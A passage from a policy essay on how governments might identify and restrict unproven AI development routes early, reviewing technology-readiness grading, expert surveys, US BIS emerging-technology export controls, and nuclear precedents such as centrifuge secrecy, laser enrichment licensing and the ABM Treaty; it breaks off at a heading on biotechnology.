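Most unproven routes will probably fail, so a government that wants to restrict one early has to work out which few are likely to succeed. Officials can grade how mature a technology is, ask experts, track public evidence of research, or gather intelligence on other countries' programmes. None of these approaches directly measures whether a route will match the leading method at full scale, which is what matters most.

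### Grading maturity

The standard scale is the technology readiness level, which NASA began developing in the 1970s to judge whether equipment was ready for a space mission. It has nine levels. At level 1, researchers have observed a basic principle. At level 3, an experiment has shown that the idea can work, and at level 4, a component works in the laboratory. At level 6, a prototype works in realistic conditions, and at level 9, the finished system has worked in actual use. An assessor checks the evidence for each of a system's critical components and normally gives the whole system the grade of its least mature part.

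This is a useful check on announcements. A photonic processor that runs BERT should get a middling grade for running models but a very low one for training large ones.

The scale measures whether a method works, but not whether it is worth using. Decentralised training would score highly because it has produced a finished model, Covenant-72B, yet it still operates at a far smaller scale than the leading method. The levels also don't predict how quickly a method will advance, since moving from level 4 to level 5 can take a year or never happen.

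### Asking experts

In a typical survey, researchers give a date or a probability for each milestone on a list, and the organisers combine the answers. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, participants answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons between rounds. Experts often know about unpublished failures, which are hard to learn about any other way.

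AI researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance was 2116.

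The people who know most about an unproven route such as photonic computing usually work on it, and their funding depends on its prospects. Specialists in ordinary chips have less reason to exaggerate but know less about the technology. A sensible survey would ask both groups and report their answers separately.

### Papers, patents, hiring and investment

Analysts who track research choose search terms, collect the matching papers and patents, discard the irrelevant ones, and look at how quickly the number grows and who is producing them. Papers give the earliest signal, but a new idea may not yet have a name to search for. Patents are better evidence that a company hopes to sell something, though patent offices normally publish applications only after 18 months. Job advertisements can show a change of stage, because a company that recruits many packaging and test engineers is probably preparing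 to manufacture.

Investment data show how much outsiders will risk on a route, but many deals stay private. *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof, 2021), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, cites an estimate that American AI start-ups attracted just over $17 billion of foreign investment in 2019 and 2020. Undisclosed funding might have been twice that.

All of these indicators measure attention. A route that becomes fashionable attracts more papers, start-ups and job advertisements whether or not it is close to working.

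### Intelligence on foreign programmes

Much of the public work on China's alternative routes comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University whose analysts read Chinese-language sources. *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021) described a state-backed attempt to achieve AI breakthroughs by modelling human cognition.

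In a later study, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) gathered scientists' public statements, government plans and research papers. They found several senior scientists who doubt that language models alone will lead to general AI. Zhu Songchun, who directs a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, argued that making existing models bigger cannot produce it. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is building a system based on spiking neural networks. Two other leading figures at the academy, Xu Bo and Pu Muming, suggested that learning rules closer to biology could improve or replace backpropagation. In May 2023, Beijing's city government also called for research into new paths to general AI, including brain-inspired ones.

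The statements and plans are good evidence of intent, but the papers are weaker evidence. Hannas and colleagues found 78 papers, reviewed 63 of them and highlighted 24 that address problems with language models. Some of those 24 are about improving language models, for example through more efficient fine-tuning, rather than pursuing another route. Doubts about the main route also don't show that an alternative works, and many Western researchers have expressed the same doubts.

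*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reports that leading state-funded institutes in China are also exploring "embodied" AI as an alternative approach. Hannas told The Washington Times (2025) that no one knows exactly how much is being spent.

Governments can also use secret sources. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes most American export rules for civilian goods with military uses, has an office for this purpose. According to the BIS *Emerging Technology Division* page, the office's staff use intelligence and global trade data to assess a technology's maturity, its supply chain and whether other countries can provide it. They still have less information than nuclear inspectors, to whom many states must declare some of their research.

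### How accurate technology forecasts have been

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright had a panel check the list for his paper *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be both correct and on time, but about 80% of those about computers and communications.

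*An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) compared many forecasts with what happened. Near-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts were comparatively good at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when. Some developments came earlier than forecast and others later, so an official could not correct the timing simply by assuming that everything arrives late.

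Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and subject specialists had given it 8.6%.

The good results for computing come largely from trends already under way, such as falling chip prices. Restricting a route early instead requires choosing among rival routes when most have no trend to extend, and none of these studies tested that skill.

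### The American attempt

The main official attempt to identify technologies early began with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Section 1758 requires the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, and requires the Commerce Department to control their export. The Act turned an existing power into a duty. *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, by the law firm Akin Gump, explains that since 2012 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had been able to control almost any unlisted item temporarily while it sought agreement from allies.

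When Congress created this duty, it was also reforming the committee that screens foreign investment. Some members wanted that committee to review American companies' joint ventures abroad. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul on BIS Decision to Change Terminology, Dodge Statutory Responsibility*, legislators dropped that proposal in exchange for BIS's work on emerging and foundational technologies. Companies dealing in the technologies BIS listed would also have to report certain foreign investments to the investment committee.

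The Act does not define "emerging" or "foundational", but it requires officials to consider whether other countries are developing a technology, how a control would affect American research, and whether the control would limit the technology's spread.

BIS asked the public for help on 19 November 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) set out 14 categories:

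- biotechnology
- AI and machine learning
- positioning, navigation and timing
- microprocessors
- advanced computing
- data analytics
- quantum information and sensing
- logistics
- additive manufacturing, such as 3D printing
- robotics
- brain-computer interfaces
- hypersonics
- advanced materials
- advanced surveillance

Rafaelof counts 45 sample technologies within these categories. The AI category included deepfakes, "AI chipsets" and expert systems, which had their commercial boom in the 1980s. The notice mentioned neither photonic nor neuromorphic chips. Its closest match to an unproven hardware route was "memory-centric logic", under advanced computing. BIS also asked how mature a technology should be before the agency considers controlling it, which is the central question about any early control.

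### What industry answered

BIS received 246 responses. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2019), which represents American chip companies, wanted a narrow definition. A technology would qualify only if BIS proved that it was still in development, was essential to national security, had a specific military or intelligence use, and was neither available nor under development abroad. The association also asked BIS to delay any control until allies could adopt the same one, and to drop controls that allies had not accepted after three years, with rare exceptions.

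It mainly argued that because American companies had only about half of the world chip market, a control the United States imposed alone would restrict them without necessarily keeping the technology from China. *How Stringent Export Controls on Emerging Technologies Would Harm the U.S. Economy* (2019), from the Washington think tank ITIF, estimated that controls could cost American companies $14.1 billion to $56.3 billion in exports over five years, depending on how strict the controls were.

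The argument is reasonable, but the proposed definition would rule out most early controls on AI routes. China has a national research effort in photonic computing, so photonic computing would not meet it, however promising it became. The definition would suit a technology that only Americans understood, but few AI routes are likely to stay that way for long.

### How few controls followed

BIS first used the label "emerging technologies" for new controls in June 2020. Rafaelof reports that these controls covered 24 items related to chemical and biological weapons, pathogens and toxins, and appeared to have no direct connection to the 14 categories. The main groups of controls since then are below. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which appears twice, is a group of countries that coordinate their export controls.

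| Date | What BIS controlled | Agreement with other countries |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 24 items related to chemical and biological weapons | Part of carrying out multilateral controls |
| October 2020 | Six technologies, including chip-making tools and hacking tools | Wassenaar Arrangement, December 2019 |
| August 2022 | Two semiconductor materials, design software for advanced transistors, and a type of engine combustion | Wassenaar Arrangement, December 2021 |
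| September 2024 | Quantum computers, chip-making tools, advanced transistors and metal 3D printing | Several partners had similar controls |

Two law firms describe how closely these rules followed earlier agreements. *Commerce Publishes New Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2020) covers the second group, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Established on Four Emerging and Foundational Technologies* covers the third. Section 1758 was meant to find technologies that existing control lists had missed, but BIS used it largely to adopt controls that other governments also wanted.

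One early exception was a temporary control that BIS imposed in January 2020 on software that uses neural networks to analyse geospatial images. BIS used the older power of 2012 and never said that the control was part of its work on emerging technologies.

The controls are hard to count because BIS does not list them separately. Some are new entries on the main control list, and others are sub-paragraphs of old ones. The Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Highlights Commerce Actions Supporting Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies* put the total at 37 in October 2020, but eight months later Rafaelof still described the list as unfinished. *Export Controls* (2025), from GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress, says that BIS had sent Congress ten reports on Section 1758, but it gives no total for the controls.

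Work on "foundational" technologies was even slower. BIS asked for comments in August 2020 and received 54, but it had not named any candidate technologies. In 2022 it stopped distinguishing "emerging" from "foundational" technologies and began to call both "Section 1758 technologies". One of its officials gave the reason in slides for the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Brain Computer Interface Export Controls Conference* (2023). Four marine toxins seem foundational because they occur in nature, but emerging because there are new ways of producing them. Michael McCaul, then the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused BIS of dodging its duty. As chairman he later released a review that found BIS had not created strong regulations under the Act, which is summarised in the committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS*.

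The same slides, which did not state an official position, also explain why the Act produced so few early controls. BIS would control specific items with specific technical parameters, not any of the 14 categories as a whole, and would look for pieces of technology "mature enough for control". This is a sensible way to write a rule that exporters can follow, but it excludes most unproven routes because nobody yet knows which parameters will matter.

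Limited staffing may have contributed. GAO found that the part of BIS that writes rules and reviews licences had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while the number of licence applications it processed rose by 53% between 2013 and 2023.

If most candidate technologies never mature, a good process should reject most of them, so a small number of controls doesn't prove that the process failed. Rafaelof's criticism that BIS had not made its method clear is more damaging. Without published decisions on the 45 sample technologies, outsiders could not tell which ones BIS had rejected and which it had never considered.

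The 2024 quantum rule is the closest to an early control, because quantum computers had not yet beaten ordinary ones at commercially useful work, but it came six years after the Act. BIS was still adding to the controls in June 2026, when it sent another rule to the White House for review, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026).

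### Misses and false alarms

Graphics processors are the clearest example of a route that was spotted late. Nvidia released software in 2007 that let programmers use them for general calculation. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto trained a neural network called AlexNet on two gaming cards and won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The main American rule on advanced AI chips came ten years later, in October 2022 (discussed at length in Semiconductor Industry Association, 2023). BIS had already named AI chipsets in 2018, so officials had noticed the technology four years before the rule. Even if they had noticed it earlier, the decision would not have been easy, because in 2012 these processors were ordinary consumer products and a control would have mostly affected people who played games.

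The transformer drew even less notice. Its inventors, most of them at Google, published the design in June 2017 and tested it mainly on machine translation. In November 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave machine translation as its example of language technology but did not mention the transformer. The first American control on the trained weights of AI models came in January 2025. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the control's threshold of 10^26 operations. The government never enforced the control, and BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*.

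Better forecasting would probably not have led to export controls on the transformer, because the design was in a published paper and American export rules exempt published research.

Optical computing has been a false alarm for decades. Bell Laboratories demonstrated an optical processor in 1990, and an Israeli company, Lenslet, announced one in 2003 that it said could perform 8 trillion operations a second, but neither displaced electronic chips. Governments put optical and neural computers on their control lists long before either was a practical rival to ordinary machines.

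Foreign programmes cause false alarms too. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers based on logic programming. American and British officials responded with large programmes of their own. Japan spent roughly $400 million, and the project ended in 1992 with little commercial success. Western observers had understood Japan's intentions but overestimated the technology. CSET's work on China could be wrong in the same way, since most of its evidence concerns what Chinese institutions are trying to do.

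### The hardware lottery

However, a route that seemed to be a false alarm may work later. Neural networks disappointed their backers for decades before 2012. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, offered an explanation in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argues that a research idea can look like a failure because it suits the chips and software of its day badly, while another can win because it suits them well, even if it is no better than its rivals.

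Hooker's main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had backpropagation and the basic design of image-recognition networks by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time did calculations largely one after another and were far too slow. Graphics processors do many simple calculations at once, which is what these networks need. Hooker cites a 2012 experiment that used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

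A poor result on today's chips is therefore weak evidence against a training method. Predictive coding, for instance, has a slow settling phase that an analogue circuit might complete almost at once. Similarly, a new chip may look useless because nobody has yet found a training method that suits it. An official who assesses chips and training methods separately could reject a chip and a method that work well together.

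Hooker's argument is hard to use for prediction, because the supporters of almost any failed idea can blame the hardware. Officials can ask supporters to name the operation that runs badly on a GPU, and to show on a small problem that their method would win if that operation ran well. This test would rule out many weak claims, though it would not prove that the method works at full size.

### How much a screen can tell

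Even a fairly good method of spotting routes will produce mostly false alarms if few routes succeed. The following figures are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. Suppose that 5% of candidate routes eventually mature, and that a screen flags 70% of those and 20% of the rest. If *p* is the share that mature, *s* the share of maturing routes that the screen flags and *f* the share of the others that it flags, the chance that a flagged route will mature is

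*ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*] = (0.05 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 16%.

Of 2,000 candidate routes, 100 would mature. The screen would flag 70 of them, along with 380 that never work. A flagged route is about three times as likely to work as the average candidate, but about five out of six flagged routes still fail.

A second screen helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose it is as accurate as the first and independent of it, meaning that their errors on any route are unrelated. It would flag 49 of the 70 maturing routes and only 76 of the 380 others. A route with two flags would have a 49/125, or about 39%, chance of maturing. But officials who wait for both flags would miss 51 of the 100 maturing routes. If they acted on either flag, they would miss only 9 but have 775 routes to deal with.

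| Rule | Routes flagged | Share that mature | Maturing routes missed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 450 | 16% | 30 |
| Either of two independent screens | 775 | 12% | 9 |
| Both of two independent screens | 125 | 39% | 51 |
| Both of two overlapping screens | 329 | 19% | 37 |

The last row covers the case where the two screens tend to make the same mistakes. Of the routes the first screen flagged, the second also flags 90% of those that mature and 70% of those that fail. Each screen is as accurate as before, but the second screen's agreement now adds very little evidence that a route will mature.

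Real screens probably overlap a good deal, because investors read the same papers that analysts count, and surveyed experts have heard about the same demonstrations. The hardware lottery adds another shared error, because all of these people judge a training method by how it performs on the chips they have. A laboratory with no stake in the route could provide a more independent check by testing an actual device and measuring its energy use, including the lasers, converters and memory.

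## What early controls on nuclear technology achieved

Nuclear officials have had to judge unproven technologies since the 1950s, and some of their decisions are now old enough to assess. Most of those decisions concerned uranium enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel with 3% to 5%, and weapons need far more. Engineers know many ways to enrich uranium, so enrichment has rival routes, as AI does. A method that makes reactor fuel can usually make weapon material too, and one that is too expensive for a power company may still suit a government that wants a bomb.

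### The gas centrifuge

A gas centrifuge separates uranium isotopes by spinning uranium very fast as a gas. American scientists tried the method during the Second World War and dropped it, partly because the trial machines kept breaking down. They chose gaseous diffusion instead, which was more reliable but needed enormous plants and a great deal of electricity.

The United States first tried to deny the centrifuge to another country in 1954. According to Burr (2015), who directs the nuclear history project at the National Security Archive, Brazil wanted to buy three machines from a firm in West Germany, which the Western allies still occupied. The machines would have needed many years to produce enough uranium for one bomb, but the State Department objected and the occupation authorities refused permission. West Germany soon gained control of its own exports, and within a few years Brazil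 had its centrifuges, which an American official later described as "slightly obsolete".

By 1960 American officials had better reasons to worry. Gernot Zippe, who had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, had brought an improved design to the University of Virginia. Union Carbide, a government contractor, estimated that an industrial country such as Sweden could produce weapon material with centrifuges in about five years, a country such as Brazil in six and a half, and one such as Egypt in eight with foreign help. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear programme, thought that 20 countries could build a plant.

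Nobody in the West had shown that a centrifuge plant would work, though. A plant needs thousands of connected centrifuges, and Union Carbide had found no sign that anyone had run even two together. As far as Washington knew, centrifuges worked in the laboratory but their performance at full scale was unknown. The Soviet Union had secretly opened a pilot plant in 1957.

In 1960 and 1961 the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed informally to classify new centrifuge research and control exports. They could do little about what scientists had already published. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress that keeping the secret might be "almost entirely impossible" but was "worth trying". Arthur Hartman of the State Department warned that secrecy could hold back the technology and make other countries suspect the Germans of working on weapons.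 The negotiations also drew attention to the centrifuge when someone leaked them, and in October 1960 American newspapers reported on their front pages that a cheap route to the bomb might exist.

The four governments kept developing the technology they were hiding, a strategy Acton calls "develop and deny" in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands later formed Urenco, a company that made centrifuges a commercial success. In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch contractor, took designs home, and his network later sold the technology abroad. Acton notes that Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all run enrichment plants with technology taken illicitly from Urenco. The most damaging leak therefore came from the allies' own programme, after they had made centrifuges work.

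### How much delay secrecy bought

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who once advised the State Department, has studied this question most closely. In *Zippe's Centrifuges*, the historian Wellerstein (2012) recommends Kemp's *The End of Manhattan* (2012) as the best account of how the centrifuge, more or less abandoned during the war, became the main proliferation worry of later decades. For a second paper, Kemp examined 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says that technology was a real barrier at first but slowly stopped being one in the 1970s and 1980s. Ordinary manufacturing had caught up with the centrifuge, which had hardly changed.

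Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports Kemp's finding that 14 countries succeeded with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp concludes that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export controls can restrict. Kemp would therefore put more effort into changing states' reasons for wanting weapons.

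On those dates, the barrier lasted between ten and thirty years after the 1960 agreement, but the agreement does not explain all of that delay. Precision engineering was hard in 1960 whether or not the designs were secret. Many states also did not want a bomb. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but did not go on to build a bomb, and neither have most other countries with the technology.

Secrecy and export controls probably had some effect. Pakistan would have had little reason to steal designs and build a covert purchasing network if published papers and local workshops had been enough. Even with that help, Pakistan took from the mid-1970s to the early 1980s to make weapon-grade uranium, about as long as Union Carbide had estimated for a similar country. Libya bought equipment from Khan but never got a plant running. Kemp accepts that controls can make matters worse for states that manage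 research badly, such as Libya and possibly Iraq. He also accepts that controls slow the spread of higher-performance machines.

That pattern is discouraging for AI controls. The nuclear controls did most harm to the weakest programmes, but China, the country best placed to develop photonic or neuromorphic computing against American wishes, has strong laboratories and its own chip industry.

### Laser enrichment

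Laser enrichment uses finely tuned lasers to single out uranium-235. The leading version, SILEX, comes from the Australian company Silex Systems. The US Secretary of Energy classified it in June 2001, long before it was ready for commercial use. CounterPunch's *Secrets and Shortcuts* (2026), an article critical of the technology, says the public record of that decision is five sentences long.

At the time, the route looked like a failure. The United States Enrichment Corporation had abandoned the American laser programme in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion, and it gave up on SILEX too in 2003. General Electric bought the rights in 2006 and applied with Hitachi for a licence to build a full-scale plant in North Carolina.

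In March 2010 the physicist Francis Slakey and the economist Linda Cohen argued in *Nature* that the United States should discourage the technology. They reasoned that a small plant that used little power would be very hard to find by satellite, and that the public would gain little in return. In a longer article, they calculated how much households could save. American nuclear plants generated 806 billion kilowatt-hours in 2007. Fuel cost 0.45 cents per kilowatt-hour, and enrichment made up about half of that, or $1.8 billion a year. This came to $1.33 a month for each of 113.6 million households, so a technology that halved the cost of enrichment would save a household about 66 cents a month. Even if nuclear power doubled and uranium became much more expensive, they thought a household could expect to save at most 45 cents, because the developers hoped for no more than a quarter of the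 market within 15 years.

Critics replied that it was too late to stop laser enrichment and that another country would develop it anyway. Slakey and Cohen answered that hostile states have usually acquired an enrichment technology only after somebody else had proved it in industry. The history of the centrifuge supports them, at least for Pakistan and its customers. If they are right, a country that declines to perfect a dangerous technology also makes hostile states less likely to acquire it.

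The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued the licence in September 2012. Acton writes that the NRC had essentially ignored proliferation. Of the bodies with detailed knowledge of the process, only the applicant had analysed proliferation, and its study reportedly ran to seven pages, including three of author biographies.

The American Physical Society had meanwhile asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to require a proliferation assessment from every applicant for an enrichment licence. The NRC refused, explaining in *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013) that companies lack the intelligence information to write a useful one and that proliferation policy belongs to the President, Congress and the State Department. It added that the government had already assessed SILEX in 1999, before Australia transferred the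 technology, but that assessment concerned the transfer rather than the licence. According to a letter that the watchdog group POGO signed, the assessment also acknowledged that commercial success might encourage states that wanted weapons. The NRC and the rest of the government each had a reason to see the question as someone else's responsibility, and nobody weighed the licence as a whole. The commissioners did tell their staff, in *Staff Requirements* (Bavol, 2013), to review the rules periodically for technologies the NRC had never licensed.

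The market then stalled the project, as Slakey and Cohen had wanted regulation to do. *SILEX*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that low uranium prices caused the delay. The developers, now called Global Laser Enrichment, gave up the licence in January 2021, when the company changed hands. They later proposed a plant in Paducah, Kentucky, that would extract usable uranium from old government waste.

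The NRC licensed that plant on 30 November 2026. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the company has not yet made its final investment decision. The company has reached level 6 of the nine technology readiness levels and is working towards level 7. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* gives 2030 as the company's target for commercial operation.

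Nobody else has opened a commercial laser plant since 2010, so the prediction that another country would quickly take over has not come true. However, the estimate of the benefits now looks too narrow, because it counted only household bills. The main argument for the plant in 2026 is security of supply. American reactors use about 13 million units of enrichment work a year, and domestic plants produce 4.8 million. The new plant could add up to 6 million.

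Governments also made little use of the delay. CSIS still calls for a comprehensive public assessment of the risks and for ways to detect a hidden laser enrichment plant, and says that much of the debate relies on studies of older experiments. Anyone who defends an early control as a way to gain time should say who will assess the risks and develop detection methods during that time.

### A list of routes that never paid

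The Nuclear Suppliers Group consists of 48 governments that agree on conditions for nuclear exports. It began after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The group's *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* (2023) list equipment that members will export only if the buyer accepts international inspection.

The list covers enrichment by gas centrifuge, gaseous diffusion, lasers, aerodynamic separation, chemical exchange, ion exchange, plasma separation and electromagnetic separation. Only diffusion and the centrifuge have supplied the commercial market on a large scale, and World Nuclear News reports that all commercial capacity now uses centrifuges. Plasma separation, chemical exchange and ion exchange never got past pilot projects.

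A uranium enrichment method that fails commercially can still produce material for a bomb. South Africa enriched the uranium for its nuclear weapons with an aerodynamic process that could not compete with ordinary suppliers. The United States used electromagnetic separation during the Second World War, found it far too expensive and later released much of the design information. Iraq secretly built its own version in the 1980s, and inspectors discovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War. Photonic chips could likewise appeal to a government that cannot buy ordinary chips, even if they fail commercially.

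It is hard to know what the entries for unused processes have prevented, since hardly anyone has tried to export a plasma separation plant. But they place little burden on ordinary businesses, which don't buy equipment specially designed or prepared for these processes. The list also has a general heading for plants that separate uranium isotopes, so a government can argue that it covers unnamed processes too. Members amend the details as the field changes. In the 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) circulated a notice that they had revised the enrichment section because nuclear technology had developed.

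A weapons programme needed more than the specially designed equipment. Iraq had bought many general industrial goods that the list did not cover, so in 1992 the group added a second list for goods with both nuclear and other uses. The second list affects far more legitimate trade than the first. Laser enrichment poses the same difficulty, because hospitals, factories and research laboratories all use powerful lasers. A government could list a finished photonic AI processor with little effect on other trade, but many of the processor's components also go into telecommunications equipment.

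### Watching instead of banning

Neptunium and americium form as by-products in reactor fuel. A state could in principle use either in a weapon, but the IAEA's founding treaty does not count them as special fissionable material, so the agency's inspectors had no general duty to track them. By the late 1990s some countries were interested in separating them from nuclear waste, though hardly any had done so in quantity.

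In 1999 the agency's governing board decided that neptunium posed much less risk than uranium or plutonium and that americium posed practically none for the time being. It chose a voluntary scheme over a treaty change. States with the relevant plants report their exports and stocks of the separated materials. At plants that reprocess spent fuel, inspectors can check that the neptunium stays in the waste. If separation became common, the board could revisit the question with several years of records.

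The agency's annual statements have repeatedly reported no proliferation concern under the scheme. Acton also considers neptunium a lesser worry because nobody has separated it on a significant scale, though that could change. One would expect this record if the scheme worked, but also if the danger had never been serious. Because the scheme is so cheap, its designers hardly needed to know how serious the danger was. A ban on separating neptunium would have been harder to justify on such thin evidence because it would have stopped research on nuclear waste.

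The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997, goes further in monitoring research. Before the discovery in Iraq, inspectors mostly checked the nuclear material that states declared. A laboratory could test parts for a new enrichment process without using uranium and have nothing to report. Under the protocol, governments must describe the nuclear fuel cycle research they fund or control, even if it involves no nuclear material. They must also make every reasonable effort to report private research on the most sensitive subjects.

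In the American version, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a private researcher must file a form for work that "did not involve nuclear material" if it specifically concerned enrichment, reprocessing or the processing of certain wastes. The protocol exempts theoretical and basic research. A separate, older US procedure, dating from 1972, requires an inventor who finds a new way to separate isotopes to tell the government or apply for a patent. Officials then decide how much of the work to classify, following the American doctrine that some nuclear information is secret from the moment it is created.

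South Korea's case is the best evidence that declarations can reveal secret work. Its protocol came into force in February 2004, and that August it told the IAEA that government scientists had used lasers to enrich a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. The experiment might otherwise have stayed secret. The protocol's main weakness is that states can decline to join. By Acton's count, 118 of 184 eligible states had one in force in 2014, and Iran, Syria, Egypt and Algeria were among those that did not.

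### A clause for weapons that did not exist

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited defences against long-range missiles. Defences at the time used interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. The negotiators knew that lasers or other beams might replace these, so they added Agreed Statement D, under which the two sides would discuss specific limits on systems "based on other physical principles" if such systems appeared. The treaty also banned developing, testing or deploying any missile defence based in space, in the air, at sea or on mobile launchers.

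The clause caused little dispute for eleven years. Then in 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme that included space-based lasers. In October 1985 his administration declared that the treaty allowed both countries to develop and test such weapons in space and restricted only their deployment.

The dispute was largely about the word "currently" in the treaty's definition of an ABM system as one that counters missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. On the traditional reading, the three items were only examples, so the ban on space-based systems also covered lasers. On that reading, Statement D dealt with fixed, land-based lasers, which the parties could develop and test but not deploy without agreement. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, read the three items as the whole definition.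 He argued that the negotiators would not have needed Statement D if the definition already covered future technology. Defenders of the traditional reading replied that the word "currently" would have been unnecessary if the definition was limited to those three items.

Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, rejected the new reading, while Paul Nitze, another member of the team, accepted it. Senator Sam Nunn reviewed the records and concluded in 1987 that the Senate had approved the treaty under the traditional, stricter reading. Congress then refused to pay for tests that would violate that reading. The administration had already promised to follow it in practice, while maintaining that the law did not require it to. President Clinton formally restored the traditional reading in 1993, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

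The clause probably prevented some tests in space, but there is little sign that it prevented a weapon. In 1987 an American Physical Society panel found that it would take a decade or more of intensive research just to learn whether beam weapons could be effective. The United States later deployed a national missile defence that uses interceptors and radars.

The treaty's wording worked as a limit only while neither government wanted what it restricted. Once the American government did, its lawyers proposed a second interpretation, and Congress used its control of the budget to keep the first one in force. The promise to discuss future technology also did not let the Soviet Union block what the Americans built in the meantime, unless the rest of the treaty already banned it. Negotiators of an AI treaty who could not foresee a new kind of chip might well settle for a similar promise.

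The treaty drew a more useful line between research and development. Smith told the Senate in 1972 that the ban on development began when a country started field-testing a prototype, which the other side could hope to observe from outside. The treaty did not restrict laboratory research because neither side could see into the other's laboratories.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Every route to a nuclear weapon requires a material that inspectors can measure. Natural uranium is fairly common, but highly enriched uranium and plutonium are scarce and hard to make. Acton explains that, outside a reactor, the quantity of each isotope stays the same. If 1,000 kilograms of uranium-235 enter an enrichment plant, the product and the waste must together contain 1,000 kilograms of it. A shortfall too large to be a measurement error suggests that someone has taken some of it.

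This works whatever process the plant uses. Laser enrichment may escape a satellite search and a list of centrifuge parts, but it still starts with uranium. A state that secretly masters a new route must also find uranium that inspectors do not know about, and risks discovery again in doing so. But inspectors measure samples, which gives them only statistical confidence, and Iraq deceived them for years. Acton calls detecting small undeclared centrifuge plants almost certainly their biggest technical problem, but also credits inspections with an important part in making weapons spread much more slowly than nuclear technology.

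AI routes have no such common material. Compute comes closest, but a new kind of chip can replace the accelerators that regulators count, and a better training method needs fewer of them. Computation also leaves no physical residue that an inspector could measure to find out how many operations went into a finished model. Developers can copy a model, which is impossible with plutonium. All the routes do share a need for electricity, data, money and skilled people, but so does the rest of the economy.

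The slow spread of nuclear weapons, to only nine countries, is weak evidence that governments can suppress an unproven route. They did not suppress the centrifuge, but they had another chance to stop its misuse because they could also monitor uranium. An AI development route that got past an early control might face no second check, which gives governments reason both to act sooner and to expect less from doing so.

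Even the reporting duties, which look easiest to copy, depend on physical evidence. In South Korea, inspectors could visit the laboratory and check the scientists' account against the remaining uranium. Verification of the ABM Treaty relied on tests taking place in the open air. If a team tried a new learning rule on a small cluster and chose not to report it, there might be nothing for an inspector to find.

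## What early limits on biotechnology achieved

Biological research is harder to inspect than uranium enrichment, and in that respect it resembles AI. A laboratory can alter a microbe with modest equipment, and the microbe then copies itself, so inspectors cannot track it by weight as they do uranium. Governments have relied mostly on scientists' restraint and on funding agencies. Governments and scientists have tried early limits on genetic engineering, experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and an organism that nobody can yet build.

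### The pause on recombinant DNA

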